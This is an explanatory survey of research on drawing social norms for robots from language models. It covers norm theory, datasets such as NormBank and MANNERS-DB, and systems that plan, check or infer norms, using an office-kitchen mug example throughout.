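# Large language models as sources of social norm knowledge for robots

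## What is a social norm for a robot, and why ask a language model for it?

Social norms are informal rules, the expectations a group shares about what one should or should not do in a given context. Examples include keeping quiet in a library and joining the back of a queue. Robots that work among people in hospitals, offices, shops and homes constantly encounter such norms, because most tasks can be done in acceptable and unacceptable ways. Researchers who wanted a robot to respect norms used to write the rules themselves or collect them from people. Since 2023, many have instead asked a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to reply to whatever a user types.

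Many regular behaviors are not social norms. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarizes, ties norms to two kinds of expectation. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. People follow a social norm because they hold both expectations and prefer to conform when they do. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is not a social norm, since people would do it whatever they expected of others. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) uses buying coffee as an example. Getting in line to order is a norm, but taking milk is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of anyone else. A robot that learned only by watching would see two common behaviors and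 have little evidence of which one people insist on.

Norms also depend on context. Beyond the room, the same 2019 paper lists the time of day, the kind of event, who is present and in what role (guest, host, supervisor), and the role of the agent itself. A norm that depends on such conditions is a situational norm. Norms also vary in deontic force, which is how strongly a community demands or forbids an action. English terms for it range from "suggested" to "required" for demands and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" for prohibitions. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, put these grades on a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for what is permitted, to +1 for the strongest prescription.

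### A rule for the kitchen

Suppose someone in a shared office kitchen asks a robot for a mug. There are three on the counter: a clean one, a dirty one, and one that belongs to a colleague. The request doesn't specify which mug to pass, but most people would readily choose the clean one. This example is adapted from *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026), which points out that the speaker probably wants the dirty mug if people are clearing up after an event. The change of task changes which mug the robot should pass, even though the room and the wording are the same.

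For Malle, Rosen and colleagues a norm has five parts, N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩: a community S, a context C, an action A, a prescription or prohibition D with force f, and a prevalence P, the extent to which people in the community actually comply. With the community fixed and prevalence left aside, what remains is a rule with a condition, an action and a strength. One for the kitchen might read:

> shared kitchen, **and** someone wants a mug to drink from, **and** this mug belongs to somebody else → hand over this mug: −0.8

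The −0.8 is made up for illustration. A second rule could assign −0.6 to handing over a dirty mug under the same first two conditions. Without the phrase "to drink from", the second rule would also stop the robot from passing the dirty mug to the person at the sink.

Norm strengths matter when norms conflict. In the scheme that Malle and colleagues proposed in 2020, the planner (the part of a robot system that turns a goal into a sequence of actions) looks for the way to reach the goal that violates norms least. Efficiency counts as one more norm, and their example gives it a mild strength of +0.3. Suppose the clean mug is gone. Handing over the colleague's mug counts as a violation of 0.8 and handing over the dirty one counts as 0.6, while washing the dirty one first counts as only 0.3, for the lost time. So the robot washes the mug. A stored set of norms like this, which people can read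 and a program can reason over, is an explicit norm system. The 2020 scheme was a design that had not yet been fully tested.

### Where the rules came from

The direct way to give a robot social norms was for engineers to write them. In *Explicit Representation of Social Norms for Social Robots*, Carlucci, Nardi and colleagues (2015) gave a mobile robot eleven norms, each pairing a condition with an action the robot must perform whenever the condition holds. For example, the robot greets a person when it meets them, stops and asks to pass if somebody close by is blocking the way, and says thank you after receiving help. The robot's job was to take paper from a printer to a place behind a closed door. It had no arms, so passers-by had to load the paper and open the door.

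None of the eleven norms mentions paper or doors. A second list connected them to the job by stating, for example, that the robot needs help before a person loads the paper and has received help afterwards. A program combined the two lists with the robot's original plan and inserted the courtesies at the right points, which lengthened the plan from 12 actions to 34. This arrangement lets engineers reuse the norms in another building or for another task, and switch any of them off. In 70 runs in a university corridor, with people who had not been warned, the robot finished the job with human help 42% of the time, and in another 42% the person did not answer. Carlucci and colleagues did not present these runs as a test of whether the norms helped.

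Each of their norms applies whenever its condition is true, and none has a strength, so the system cannot represent that thanking someone matters less than getting out of their way. The engineers also chose which norms to include based on their own idea of good manners.

Asking people fixes the second weakness. In the 2020 study, Malle and colleagues showed 80 online participants pictures of four scenes each, drawn from a set of eight that included a library, a beach, a restaurant and a boardroom. Participants had up to a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there or, in the other half of the design, what one is not allowed to do. They produced between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene on average, and the researchers kept the ten most common of each type. In a follow-up, 100 people saw a scene with 14 candidate norms, half from that scene's list and half from other scenes, and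 judged which ones applied. They accepted the scene's own prescriptions almost unanimously. They agreed less on its prohibitions and were less successful at rejecting prohibitions from other scenes.

The plan was to load the results into a robot as a starting norm base and let people correct it in a game, where the robot proposes actions and the players object. For our kitchen, a researcher would show people the counter and ask what one should and should not do with each mug. The −0.8 would then be based on what people think, but every scene would need its own study.

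### Why this scales badly

The same data suggest that such studies would have to cover many scenes. Of the 80 most common prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) appeared in only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions (46%). These percentages probably overstate how much norms differ between scenes, because the eight scenes were as varied as a cave, a harvest and a jogging path, and each list stopped at ten entries, which left little room for overlap. An office kitchen and a hospital kitchen surely share more norms than a cave and a boardroom do. But even after a generous correction, a robot that has learned the norms of a library would know very few of the norms of a beach.

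Exceptions make norms harder to specify, even for a single room. Malle and colleagues imagine a nursing robot with the norm "be quiet in a patient's room". The robot must also answer when the patient asks a question and announce itself when it brings medication. Logicians call such a norm defeasible, meaning that it holds by default but can be overridden by further facts. The proposed remedy is to treat each exception as a narrower context with its own rules. This works, but the number of contexts grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts about the kitchen, such as whether the mug is clean, whether it has an owner and whether the speaker is a guest, allow 1,024 combinations. Most of them need no special rule, but someone still has to find the ones that do.

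Survey effort grows in the same way. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings of how appropriate 37 everyday behaviors are in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Rating these 555 combinations took 555 participants, who each gave 50 ratings. The ratings cover one country and barely address roles. Distinguishing five roles would raise the number of combinations to 2,775.

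The *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Robotics Challenges and Vision (RCV2013)* (2014) had already called the problem space of social norms "infinite", and noted that screaming alone at home differs from screaming at a sporting event. The review *Systems of natural-language-facilitated human-robot cooperation* (2017) added that there was no clear standard for deciding whether a written norm was correct.

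A robot with a narrow job, however, may need only a few norms. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle speculated that people know more norms than words, but he also expected robots of the near future to have specific roles in limited surroundings. A robot in a home for the elderly doesn't need to know how to behave in a kindergarten, and eleven rules may be plenty for a machine that carries paper down one corridor. This argument becomes weaker as the job gets broader, and a household or office assistant that takes requests in ordinary speech has about as broad a job as a robot can have.

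### What a language model offers

A language model is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings. During training, it predicts what comes next in passages of text, and the training process adjusts its settings to improve those predictions. Further training makes it useful for answering requests. The text that a user or another program gives it is called the prompt. Engineers don't have to enter a rule about mugs, and any sensible answer the model gives about them draws on regularities in what people have written.

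A vision-language model takes images or video as input as well as text, and is trained partly on large numbers of captioned images. Some of these models only score how well a caption fits an image. Others write answers to questions about an image, and developers increasingly use these to turn a robot's camera view and a spoken or written instruction into a plan.

Language models are appealing as a source of norms because a team can describe any combination of room, people and objects in a sentence and get an answer, without running a study or writing a new rule. Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University and a co-author of the mug study, described the general hope in a 2024 Tufts Now interview, *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*. If a hospital robot finds a supply closet locked, a model that has processed many texts about locked doors may produce useful suggestions about what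 to do next. Yet in the same interview he described social norms as principles that "are not written down", and if he is right, it is odd to look for them in text.

The best evidence that text carries norms anyway comes from Strimling and colleagues. They asked GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, to estimate the average American rating for each of their 555 combinations, and its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the human averages. They credit this to learning from language alone. Unwritten rules probably get into writing when somebody breaks them. Malle and colleagues observed in 2019 that nobody gets praised for standing in line, but a person who cuts in gets told off, which reveals the norm to everyone within earshot. Complaints, apologies, advice columns and novels presumably do the same for readers.

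By the same logic, there should be little text about norms that people follow without comment. Abrams and colleagues give this as a reason to expect trouble, since norms often stay implicit. Language researchers call the wider phenomenon reporting bias, meaning that what people write down is a skewed sample of what they know. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) give the standard example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to mention. They attribute this bias to principles that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975, including that speakers give as much information as the occasion calls for and no more.

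Their own study concerns image captions. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a web collection with billions of image-text pairs, really use spatial terms such as "left of", and that phrases about what is absent from a picture are about as rare. On tests of spatial relations, counting, negation and time order, openly available models scored on average 54 points below people. Many of those models date from before 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the argument about data is still relevant. Adding more captions did not fix the weakness, because caption writers keep leaving out the same things, but asking annotators specifically for the missing information did help.

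Kamath and colleagues did not test norms, so extending their result to norms is an inference, but the kitchen example makes it plausible. Someone who posts a photograph of the counter might write "much-needed coffee break" but will not mention that the blue mug is Priya's or that nobody has washed the one beside it, and the choice of mug depends on those facts. A model's output may not show that such a fact is missing. Scheutz warns in the Tufts Now interview that these models generate patterns that seem likely given what came before, with no guarantee of truth. ChatGPT once credited him with a plausible book that does not exist, and it could make up a plausible norm in the same way.

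### Knowing, recognizing, acting

A robot with perfect knowledge of norms could still pass someone the wrong mug, because following a norm takes three abilities, which researchers measure in different ways. The robot has to know the norm, in this case not to hand out other people's mugs, which a researcher can check with a written question. It has to recognize that the norm applies, which means noticing the name on the mug and inferring that the speaker wants a drink. And it has to act on the norm by moving its arm to a different mug. The 2019 paper notes that a robot programmed with the rule "if C then A" must still spot the cases where C holds and choose the specific form that A should take.

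In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) show how far apart the three can be. They gave three recent models 550 simulated everyday scenes, each with an ordinary goal and no mention of any norm. The models' plans reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and complied with the relevant norm in 24.7%. The researchers then tried different kinds of help with one of the models. Supplying general norms from NormBank, a collection of some 150,000 entries, improved compliance less than describing the relevant objects and their locations, even though that description stated no norm. In these scenes, then, the models had more trouble recognizing that a norm applied than knowing the norm. Spelling out the exact rule raised compliance further and made failures from overlooking the norm rarer. A larger share of the remaining errors involved trading the norm off against the goal, as when a robot has the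 rule about colleagues' mugs in its prompt but hands over Priya's anyway because it is the nearest.

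## What do situational norm datasets contain?

NormBank, which supplied the general norms in that experiment, is a dataset of situational norms in text form. A robot team can look up norms in such a dataset, train a model on it, or check a model's answers against it. Its usefulness depends on who wrote the entries and what the researchers asked them to judge. Two older datasets are useful comparisons. Social Chemistry 101 contains short rules about how people should behave, and MANNERS-DB contains ratings of actions a robot might take in a living room.

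### The parts of a NormBank entry

*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that people in everyday life resemble actors performing for an audience. Its scheme, SCENE, describes a situation by its setting, its environment, and the roles, attributes and behaviors of the people in it. The setting is one of 129 kinds of place, such as a bus, elevator or classroom. The environment covers other facts about the place and time, such as noise, weather, the country and whether it is a holiday. Roles include waiter and customer, while attributes are personal characteristics such as age, diet or religion. Each norm concerns one behavior, such as drinking coffee, but other behaviors can serve as conditions, since it may matter whether the coffee drinker is also at work.

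The norm labels the behavior "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". Behavior is "expected" if duty requires it or people would confidently predict it, "okay" if people permit it or find it fairly likely, and "unexpected" if people forbid it, stigmatize it or would be surprised to see it.

These labels therefore mix the two kinds of expectation that Bicchieri distinguishes. One sample entry labels growing tomatoes in a garden as unexpected when it is freezing and the gardener has no greenhouse. The gardener would lose the tomatoes, but nobody would reproach them. Yet a barista who talks about sex in a cafe gets the same label. Ziems and colleagues chose the neutral wording because they wanted to describe observable social life without ruling on what is right. But a robot that read every "unexpected" as a prohibition would infer some prohibitions that don't exist, and the entries include no measure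 of deontic force, like the −0.8 for the colleague's mug, to help it identify the real ones.

### A cigar in a limousine

Another entry from the training data, put into plain words, shows how the conditions work:

> setting: limousine; behavior: smoke a cigar
>
> the smoker is an adult, **and** the other person is older than grade-school age, **and** the other person doesn't mind smoke, **and** the limousine's rules allow smoking → okay

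Suppose it turns out that the other passenger is seven. The second condition fails, so the entry no longer applies. That alone doesn't make smoking unexpected, because an entry only covers cases in which all its conditions hold. The reversed verdict needs an entry of its own, such as this made-up one:

> setting: limousine; behavior: smoke a cigar
>
> the other person is of grade-school age or younger → unexpected

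This is the defeasibility that Malle and colleagues met in the patient's room, in a form that a program can store.

Sometimes facts that are harmless separately reverse a verdict when combined. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, it's okay for a waiter to drink soda, and it's usually okay to drink soda while working, but a waiter who is working should not drink soda. A program cannot derive the third verdict from the first two, so a person has to supply it or a model has to predict it from similar cases.

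Annotators also have to combine conditions correctly. The qualifying test for NormBank's annotators (the people who labeled the data) included a question about eating shrimp in a restaurant, which the test treated as unexpected for Jews, Hindus, vegans and vegetarians. Those four conditions need to be joined with "or", because "and" would limit the norm to diners who are all four at once. The "okay" label does need "and", because the diner must be none of the four.

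### How models and crowd workers produced the entries

The researchers used GPT-3, a long-outdated OpenAI language model, to generate the roles and behaviors. They gave it openings such as "Some roles at a casino:" and collected 928 distinct roles. They also asked for unexpected behaviors so that the list would not consist only of clichés. After cleaning, they had about 113 behaviors per setting.

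The verdicts came from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, all in the United States. Earlier projects usually showed workers a situation and asked for the norm, but Ziems and colleagues showed theirs a setting and a behavior and asked when that behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. Their method produces contrasting verdicts on the same behavior, which a model needs to learn which conditions change the verdict. Workers chose conditions from menus or typed their own, and earned a $0.18 bonus for each condition they added, which rewards detail but probably also some padding.

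The dataset contains 155,423 norms, with an average of 2.63 conditions each. That is about 1,200 norms per setting, whereas Malle and colleagues kept ten prescriptions and ten prohibitions for each scene.

Ziems and colleagues asked other people to evaluate a sample of the entries instead of reporting a coefficient of agreement between annotators, because they considered such a creative task hard to score that way. The evaluators found the conditions mutually compatible in 82.5% of cases, but judged the label correct in only 55%. Some of the disagreement reflects differences in knowledge. For example, one annotator considered it normal for Cambodians to honor their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, but another, who apparently didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. The remaining 45% are therefore not all mistakes, but a robot that retrieves an entry has no way to determine whether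 it is correct.

The researchers then trained several small language models on NormBank to predict the labels. The best, RoBERTa from 2019, was right 75.4% of the time on pairs of setting and behavior that were absent from its training data. RoBERTa is now outdated, and this was a fairly easy test of new situations. A model could have trained on many restaurant norms before judging a new behavior in a restaurant, so the score doesn't show how accurate it would be in an unfamiliar kind of place. The researchers also scored the predictions against the workers' own labels, and the workers didn't always agree.

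In a second task, models received a setting, a behavior and a label, and had to write the conditions under which the label would apply. Evaluators judged 61% of the outputs from a late version of GPT-3 correct, compared with 55% of the human entries. This difference may not mean much, because Ziems and colleagues found GPT-3's answers more conventional, and conventional answers are easier to approve.

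### Rules of thumb about other people's troubles

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) covers an even wider range of situations but gives much less context for each. It contains 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 70% are titles from an advice column and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. The rest are sentences from everyday stories. Crowd workers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb inspired by these situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

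Workers had to write rules that made sense without the original situation and applied beyond it, as if they were teaching a five-year-old, so the rules lost much of their context. The blender rule's only condition is the hour, and many rules have no conditions at all. A random sample of nine rules about smoking includes "You should not smoke inside" and "It's bad to smoke." Unlike the limousine entry, none of the nine describes circumstances in which smoking is acceptable.

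Unlike NormBank, Social Chemistry 101 records how serious a rule is. Workers rated the action in each rule on a five-step scale from very bad to very good, and rated the cultural pressure for or against it on another. The second rating comes close to deontic force. Workers also estimated how many people would agree with the rule, and marked whether it concerned morality, social norms or only advice. A team could use these labels to filter out the advice.

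The choice of sources matters more for a robot because people write to forums about conflicts, such as "banning my ex from my Spotify account," and few write about everyday choices such as which mug to pass. It is also difficult to check whose judgments the ratings reflect. Forbes and colleagues describe their 137 workers as a group, 94% of whom had spent at least ten years in the United States, but the public release leaves out the annotators' demographics. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), which used 400 of the rules, each with labels from 50 people, had to ask the dataset's creators for that information.

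### A robot in a simulated living room

In *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020) asked people directly about a robot's behaviour. For their dataset, MANNERS-DB, they generated 1,000 scenes of a living room, with people, children and animals in varying positions and sometimes music playing. They gathered 15 opinions per scene from English-speaking crowd workers, who rated how appropriate it would be for the robot to vacuum, mop, carry various things or start a conversation, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Vacuuming and carrying furniture scored poorly when the robot was very close to people, but starting a conversation scored better at close range.

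Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for how consistently ratings rise and fall together, was 0.885 for actions in the area around the robot and 0.851 for actions in a particular direction. Both values are above the usual threshold of 0.70, but alpha can be high even when some raters are always stricter than others. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) still separates scenes on which raters broadly agreed from scenes on which they did not. It also describes an extended version, MannersDB+, with three robot models, nine actions and 9,238 annotators.

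For the mug in the office kitchen, the three datasets would give a robot quite different help:

| Dataset | Who judged | Whose behavior | Format | What the robot could look up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormBank | Crowd workers in the United States | People in particular roles | Setting, behavior and conditions with one of three labels | When people may use a colleague's mug, if that behavior is on the list |
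| Social Chemistry 101 | Crowd workers, nearly all long-term US residents | People | One-sentence rule with ratings | "You should respect other people's property" |
| MANNERS-DB | English-speaking crowd workers | A robot | Scores from 1 to 5 for each action in a scene | Whether to carry a small object this close to these people |

MANNERS-DB is the only one of the three about robots, and it has nothing on who owns the mug.

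### From the dataset to the robot

Before using a NormBank entry, a robot must establish that its conditions hold. A camera can show that a child is present or that a room is crowded, but not that a passenger minds smoke, and guessing a diner's religion from an image would be unreliable and offensive. Most of NormBank's conditions are roles and personal attributes. SCENE has no category for individual objects, so a worker who wanted to mention a dirty mug would have to include it in the behavior or type in a new condition. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues gained more from describing objects than from adding NormBank norms.

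MANNERS-DB has a similar problem, though its scene descriptions are numerical. Tjomsland and colleagues trained a network that predicted ratings with a typical error of about half a point, but its input was 29 values from the simulator, including the exact distances to the three nearest people. A real robot has to estimate these values. *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) uses images instead, although they are still synthetic. Software splits each image into the room and the people in it, and a network combines the two to predict the scores. The paper also adds OfficeDB, with 3,000 scenes from five office spaces, because a crowd suggests a party in a living room but a meeting in a meeting room.

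The annotators' location limits how well the entries describe norms in other places. NormBank's menu lists 195 countries, but people in the United States filled in the norms, so an entry about Cambodia records what an American worker believed about Cambodia in 2022. The qualifying test also assumed that Hinduism forbids shellfish, although many Hindus in Bengal consider prawns a delicacy.

A norm for people may not fit a robot. NormBank doesn't specify whether a machine that clears tables counts as a waiter, and many of the behaviors it lists, such as drinking and praying, are irrelevant to machines. The distance a robot should keep from people is better studied. Tjomsland and colleagues cite evidence that people at first want a robot to stay about as far away as an acquaintance would, and let it come closer once they are used to it. The preferred distance also depends on what the robot looks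 like.

### Newer datasets for robots

Several datasets from 2026 focus on the robot's choices. *RobotValues* (2026) labels 59,612 candidate actions for household robots, using one list of robot norms and another of human values. It separates what is visible in the scene from background facts about the household, so a developer can see which information a camera would miss. Zhao and colleagues built scenes for NormAct that cover norms such as respecting belongings and washing used dishes, and paired each norm with the visual evidence for it and the change of action it requires. However, these scenes serve as a test, and the model is not shown the norm.

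People can disagree about norms even when the norms are written for robots. In the dataset by Abrams and colleagues, people chose which object a robot should hand over. For the norm with the most questions, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.215, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The pool of annotators may be widening. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) paid its annotators about ¥150 an hour, which suggests they were in China. It covers only helpful service scenarios and warns that good results on it are not evidence that a robot is ready for use. *ACME* (2026) provides data on movement through shared spaces from several cultures and robot bodies. *StARS* (2026) combines MannersDB+ with SocNav1, an older dataset of human ratings of robot navigation.

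*LUDIUS* (2026) instead gives the robot the rules of one particular house, which avoids the question of what people in general expect. However, a model that obeys a familiar rule may only be doing what it would have done without the rule. To test for this, *LUDIUS* rebuilt 11 episodes with the relevant rules reversed and changed the scoring to match. Some models that had succeeded under the original rules also adapted to the reversed ones, which they could not have done from knowledge of ordinary customs alone.

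## How does a norm from a language model enter a robot's plan?

A norm in a dataset or a model's training text matters only if it changes what the robot does. Engineers have connected norms to robots' actions in several ways, and in each, the norm can fail to affect the action at a different point.

| Route | What the model receives | What the model returns | Where the norm can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
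| Trust the planner | A goal and a description of the scene | A plan or a program | The model overlooks the norm, or the robot has no skill for following it |
| Check the plan | A plan or a list of events, usually with some norms | A verdict on each norm | The model misses a violation, or the description leaves out the decisive fact |
| Infer a rule | A few examples of accepted behavior | A general rule, then an action for each new case | The rule is too narrow or too broad |
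| Add people's reasons | A description of the scene | A score for each action, which a second program corrects using people's explanations | The robot doesn't ask, or the program has no category for the reason |

The main systems described here ran on models from before 2025, so their scores are out of date. They also can't be ranked against each other, because each team measured something different. This is typical of the field. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models and found the research "largely exploratory", with widely varying setups and measures.

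### Trusting the planner

In the simplest case, the prompt contains a goal, a scene and a list of the robot's abilities, but no norm. Any norm in the resulting plan comes from the model's training. Norm violations are easy to overlook because the robot may still do its job. In the scenes that Zhao and colleagues designed for NormAct, a plan could reach the goal whether it followed the norm or violated it.

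A Google DeepMind system called GenEM prompts the model a little more. Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models*, used it to turn short descriptions of social situations into motion. Their wheeled robot had a movable head, a speaker and a strip of colored lights. One instruction was to acknowledge a person walking by, without speaking. It went through these steps:

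1. GPT-4 receives the instruction and describes what a person would do. It answers that acknowledging a passer-by is polite, and suggests eye contact with a smile or nod.
2. A second prompt adds the robot's abilities. The robot can turn its head but can't smile, so the model replaces the smile with a light pattern.
3. A third prompt asks for a program built from functions the robot already has.
4. If the user objects, for example by asking for an earlier nod, another call works out what to change.

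To test whether the intermediate steps helped, the researchers also had GPT-4 write the program directly from the instruction. Each version attempted each of ten behaviors five times. The full system produced 44 working programs out of 50, and the direct version produced 34. The direct version failed all five attempts at "excuse me" because its programs never checked how far away the person was.

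An experimenter then looked for breaches of social norms. On the eight behaviors that both versions could produce, the full system had 4 breaches in 36 working programs and the shortcut had 8 in 34. This suggests that asking about human behavior first helps, but the counts are small and depend on one person's judgment.

The same instructions worked less well on a simulated four-legged robot. All five of its attempts to approach a person broke a norm, in some cases because the robot headed for the person's exact position instead of stopping at a safe distance. Mahadevan and colleagues suspect this happened because the robot's movement function had no setting for distance. If so, the model may have been able to state the norm but had no easy way to apply it.

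Limiting a robot to ready-made skills has a safety benefit. Fei Xia, one of the researchers, told Communications of the ACM that the generated programs can only use predefined, safe movements. His colleague Leila Takayama added that the robot kept returning to a display of spinning colors, which was charming at first but became annoying when repeated.

The team also showed video clips to two groups, of 30 and 24 people, who rated how understandable and competent the robot's behavior was. In both studies, behaviors refined with feedback scored better than a professional animator's versions on two of the ten behaviors and worse on two. Statistical tests did not establish that the system and the animator were equivalent. The researchers had also picked the best of five or ten generated versions before filming, so the ratings may not reflect the system's typical output. For example, in the separate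 count of lapses, three of the five "excuse me" programs broke a norm, but viewers rated the chosen clip above the animator's.

### Checking the plan

A team can add a second call to the model that looks for violations before the robot moves. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, made such a check part of their proposal for "normative LLM agents". These are programs that use a language model to discover norms, reason about them and choose actions that conform. (MAS stands for multi-agent system, a group of interacting programs or robots.)

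In one example, a child under three asks a robot for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. The robot queries a model trained on childcare scenarios to check whether fetching the scissors would break any norms, and the model returns two violations. The robot then queries it for an alternative that would still let the child cut paper. The model's output is to get the mother's consent and bring safety scissors. The robot explains this to the child, and its planner turns the answer into actions. The robot also stores the new, more specific norms so that it doesn't have to query the model again.

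Savarimuthu and colleagues did not build or test this system. They acknowledge that models generate made-up facts and that engineers would need a way to convert the model's sentences into robot actions. Storing the model's answers saves time, but it would also preserve any wrong ones.

Some of the same researchers tested the violation check itself. In *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*, He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) generated 80 stories about a couple and their two young children. Each story was a list of 6 to 30 events, such as "Peter entered the study." The prompt supplied ten household norms and asked the model to judge each one as violated, not violated or impossible to determine. Three people made the same judgments for every story, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer. Because the prompt included the norms, the test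 measured whether the model could recognize violations, not whether it knew the norms.

ChatGPT-4 agreed with people 86% of the time on whether a norm was violated. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for keeping fruit and vegetables in the refrigerator to 100% for staying out of an occupied bathroom. But it missed 51% of the violations that people found, and it wrongly reported violations in 4% of the other cases. These rates imply that about a fifth of the cases were violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have scored about 79%. The missed violations matter more than the overall accuracy if a robot relies on the check to stop bad plans.

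The scoring may make the model look worse than it was. ChatGPT-4 often answered "cannot be determined", which He and colleagues counted as "no violation" because the human judges never chose it. A robot could treat the same answer as a reason to stop and ask someone.

ChatGPT-4 was also more accurate on prohibitions (90%) than on obligations (82.5%), possibly, as He and colleagues suggest, because prohibitions appear more often in training text. Another possible reason is that the list of events often leaves out a broken obligation, such as Emily not answering the phone. ChatGPT-4 may have done poorly on the refrigerator norm because many people keep some fruit and vegetables elsewhere. If ordinary habits influenced its verdicts, a checker could also miss violations of an unusual house rule.

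The researchers had to specify in the prompt who the children were, where everyone started and that nobody else was in the house. They also told the model that any event missing from the story had not happened. A robot can't safely assume that, because somebody may have washed a mug while the robot's camera was pointing elsewhere.

Recent tests of models' social judgments include images. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compares five models with human judges on text stories and 30 picture stories. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) is closer to checking a robot's options. The model must label each action listed in the prompt "should do" or "should not do" and briefly explain why. There is no "cannot be determined" label, so the test doesn't show whether a model can detect when a crucial fact is missing. Other teams check plans against formal rules or put a written "robot constitution"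 in the prompt.

### Inferring a rule from examples

Households store things in different places, so a robot can't rely on general norms alone to put them away. In *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), a robot learns a user's preferences from a few examples. A user might enter that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while black and dark purple shirts go in the closet. The program formats these placements as computer code and prompts a version of GPT-3 to add a comment summarizing them. The resulting comment is that light-colored clothes go in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet. A second prompt combines this summary with a list of new objects, and the model assigns black socks to the closet and a white shirt to the drawer.

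Strictly speaking, TidyBot learns one person's preferences, which needn't be social norms. The same method could also learn a household's norms.

The researchers tested the method on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five places for objects. The method put 91.2% of new objects where the user wanted them. When the model was given the same examples but did not summarize them, accuracy fell to 78.5%. Without any examples, it was 45.6%, partly because the scenarios deliberately included many different ways of sorting. Wu and colleagues describe the placements made without examples as sensible but wrong for the particular user, which is the risk of relying on general knowledge in somebody's home.

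Accuracy rose to 97.5% when people wrote the summaries, so some of the model's errors came from its rules. The most common problem was a rule that was too narrow because it only listed the example objects. The model also sometimes merged places that the user had kept apart, for instance by turning "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers".

On a real robot, the system put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. Errors occurred when the overhead camera missed an object, the image classifier misidentified it, or the robot failed to pick it up or release it properly. None came from applying the rules, which also made recognition easier because the classifier only had to choose among the categories they mentioned. The classifier was right 95.5% of the time with those categories and 70.7% of the time with the names of all the objects in the scenario.

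TidyBot's users typed their examples in a list, but people at home are more likely to hint at what they want. In *LUDIUS*, residents' remarks can affect what the robot should do days later. For instance, whether it should bring an umbrella may depend on an earlier conversation. The 750 scored episodes span six simulated weeks.

*NormGym* (2026) tests language-model agents, without robot bodies, that must infer a community's unfamiliar norms by interacting with its members. Training the agents to predict which actions were permissible, for themselves and for others, helped somewhat but did little to improve their ability to learn from other agents' behavior. A robot that mainly watches people would face the same difficulty.

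### Two routes to a mug

Suppose someone in the office kitchen asks for a mug. Priya's clean blue mug is nearest, so the planner proposes handing it over. A second call to the model checks this plan against a general norm about other people's belongings. If the description given to the model includes "Priya's mug", the model should report a violation, and the planner can switch to the clean shared mug. But even a perfect checker would miss the violation if the description mentioned only "a blue mug".

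A robot that infers rules would start with what has happened in this office. Perhaps Priya has happily lent her mug to visitors three times, and people use the shared mugs freely. The model might summarize these examples as "Hand over any clean mug", and the robot would pass Priya's mug. That would be fine, and the checker's objection would be needlessly strict. But if a new colleague, Tom, brings in a mug that he doesn't want anyone else to use, the inferred rule would let the robot hand it over, which the general norm would prevent.

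With either route, the robot could hand a clean mug to the person at the sink who wants the dirty one. The checker would allow this because it breaks no norm, and the inferred rule specifically calls for a clean mug.

### Adding people's reasons

Priya or Tom could settle the question by explaining what they mind and why. Doğan and colleagues built GRACE, a system that uses such explanations to correct a language model's verdicts. They tested it on MannersDB+, whose raters also explained their scores.

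GRACE first predicts whether people would agree about a scene. It also gives a language model a written description of the scene and asks how appropriate each action is. The model assigns a probability to each possible score, and the program averages the scores, weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives a 60% chance to a score of 2 and 40% to a score of 3, the result is 2.4. This scoring method comes from *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang and Soh, 2023), which used language models to predict human judgments without collecting new data for each situation.

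When GRACE predicts that the language model and people will agree, it uses the model's score directly. Otherwise it takes a person's explanation, such as "there is a child next to the robot", and sorts it into categories such as safety or crowding. A small neural network then combines the explanation with the model's score to produce a corrected score.

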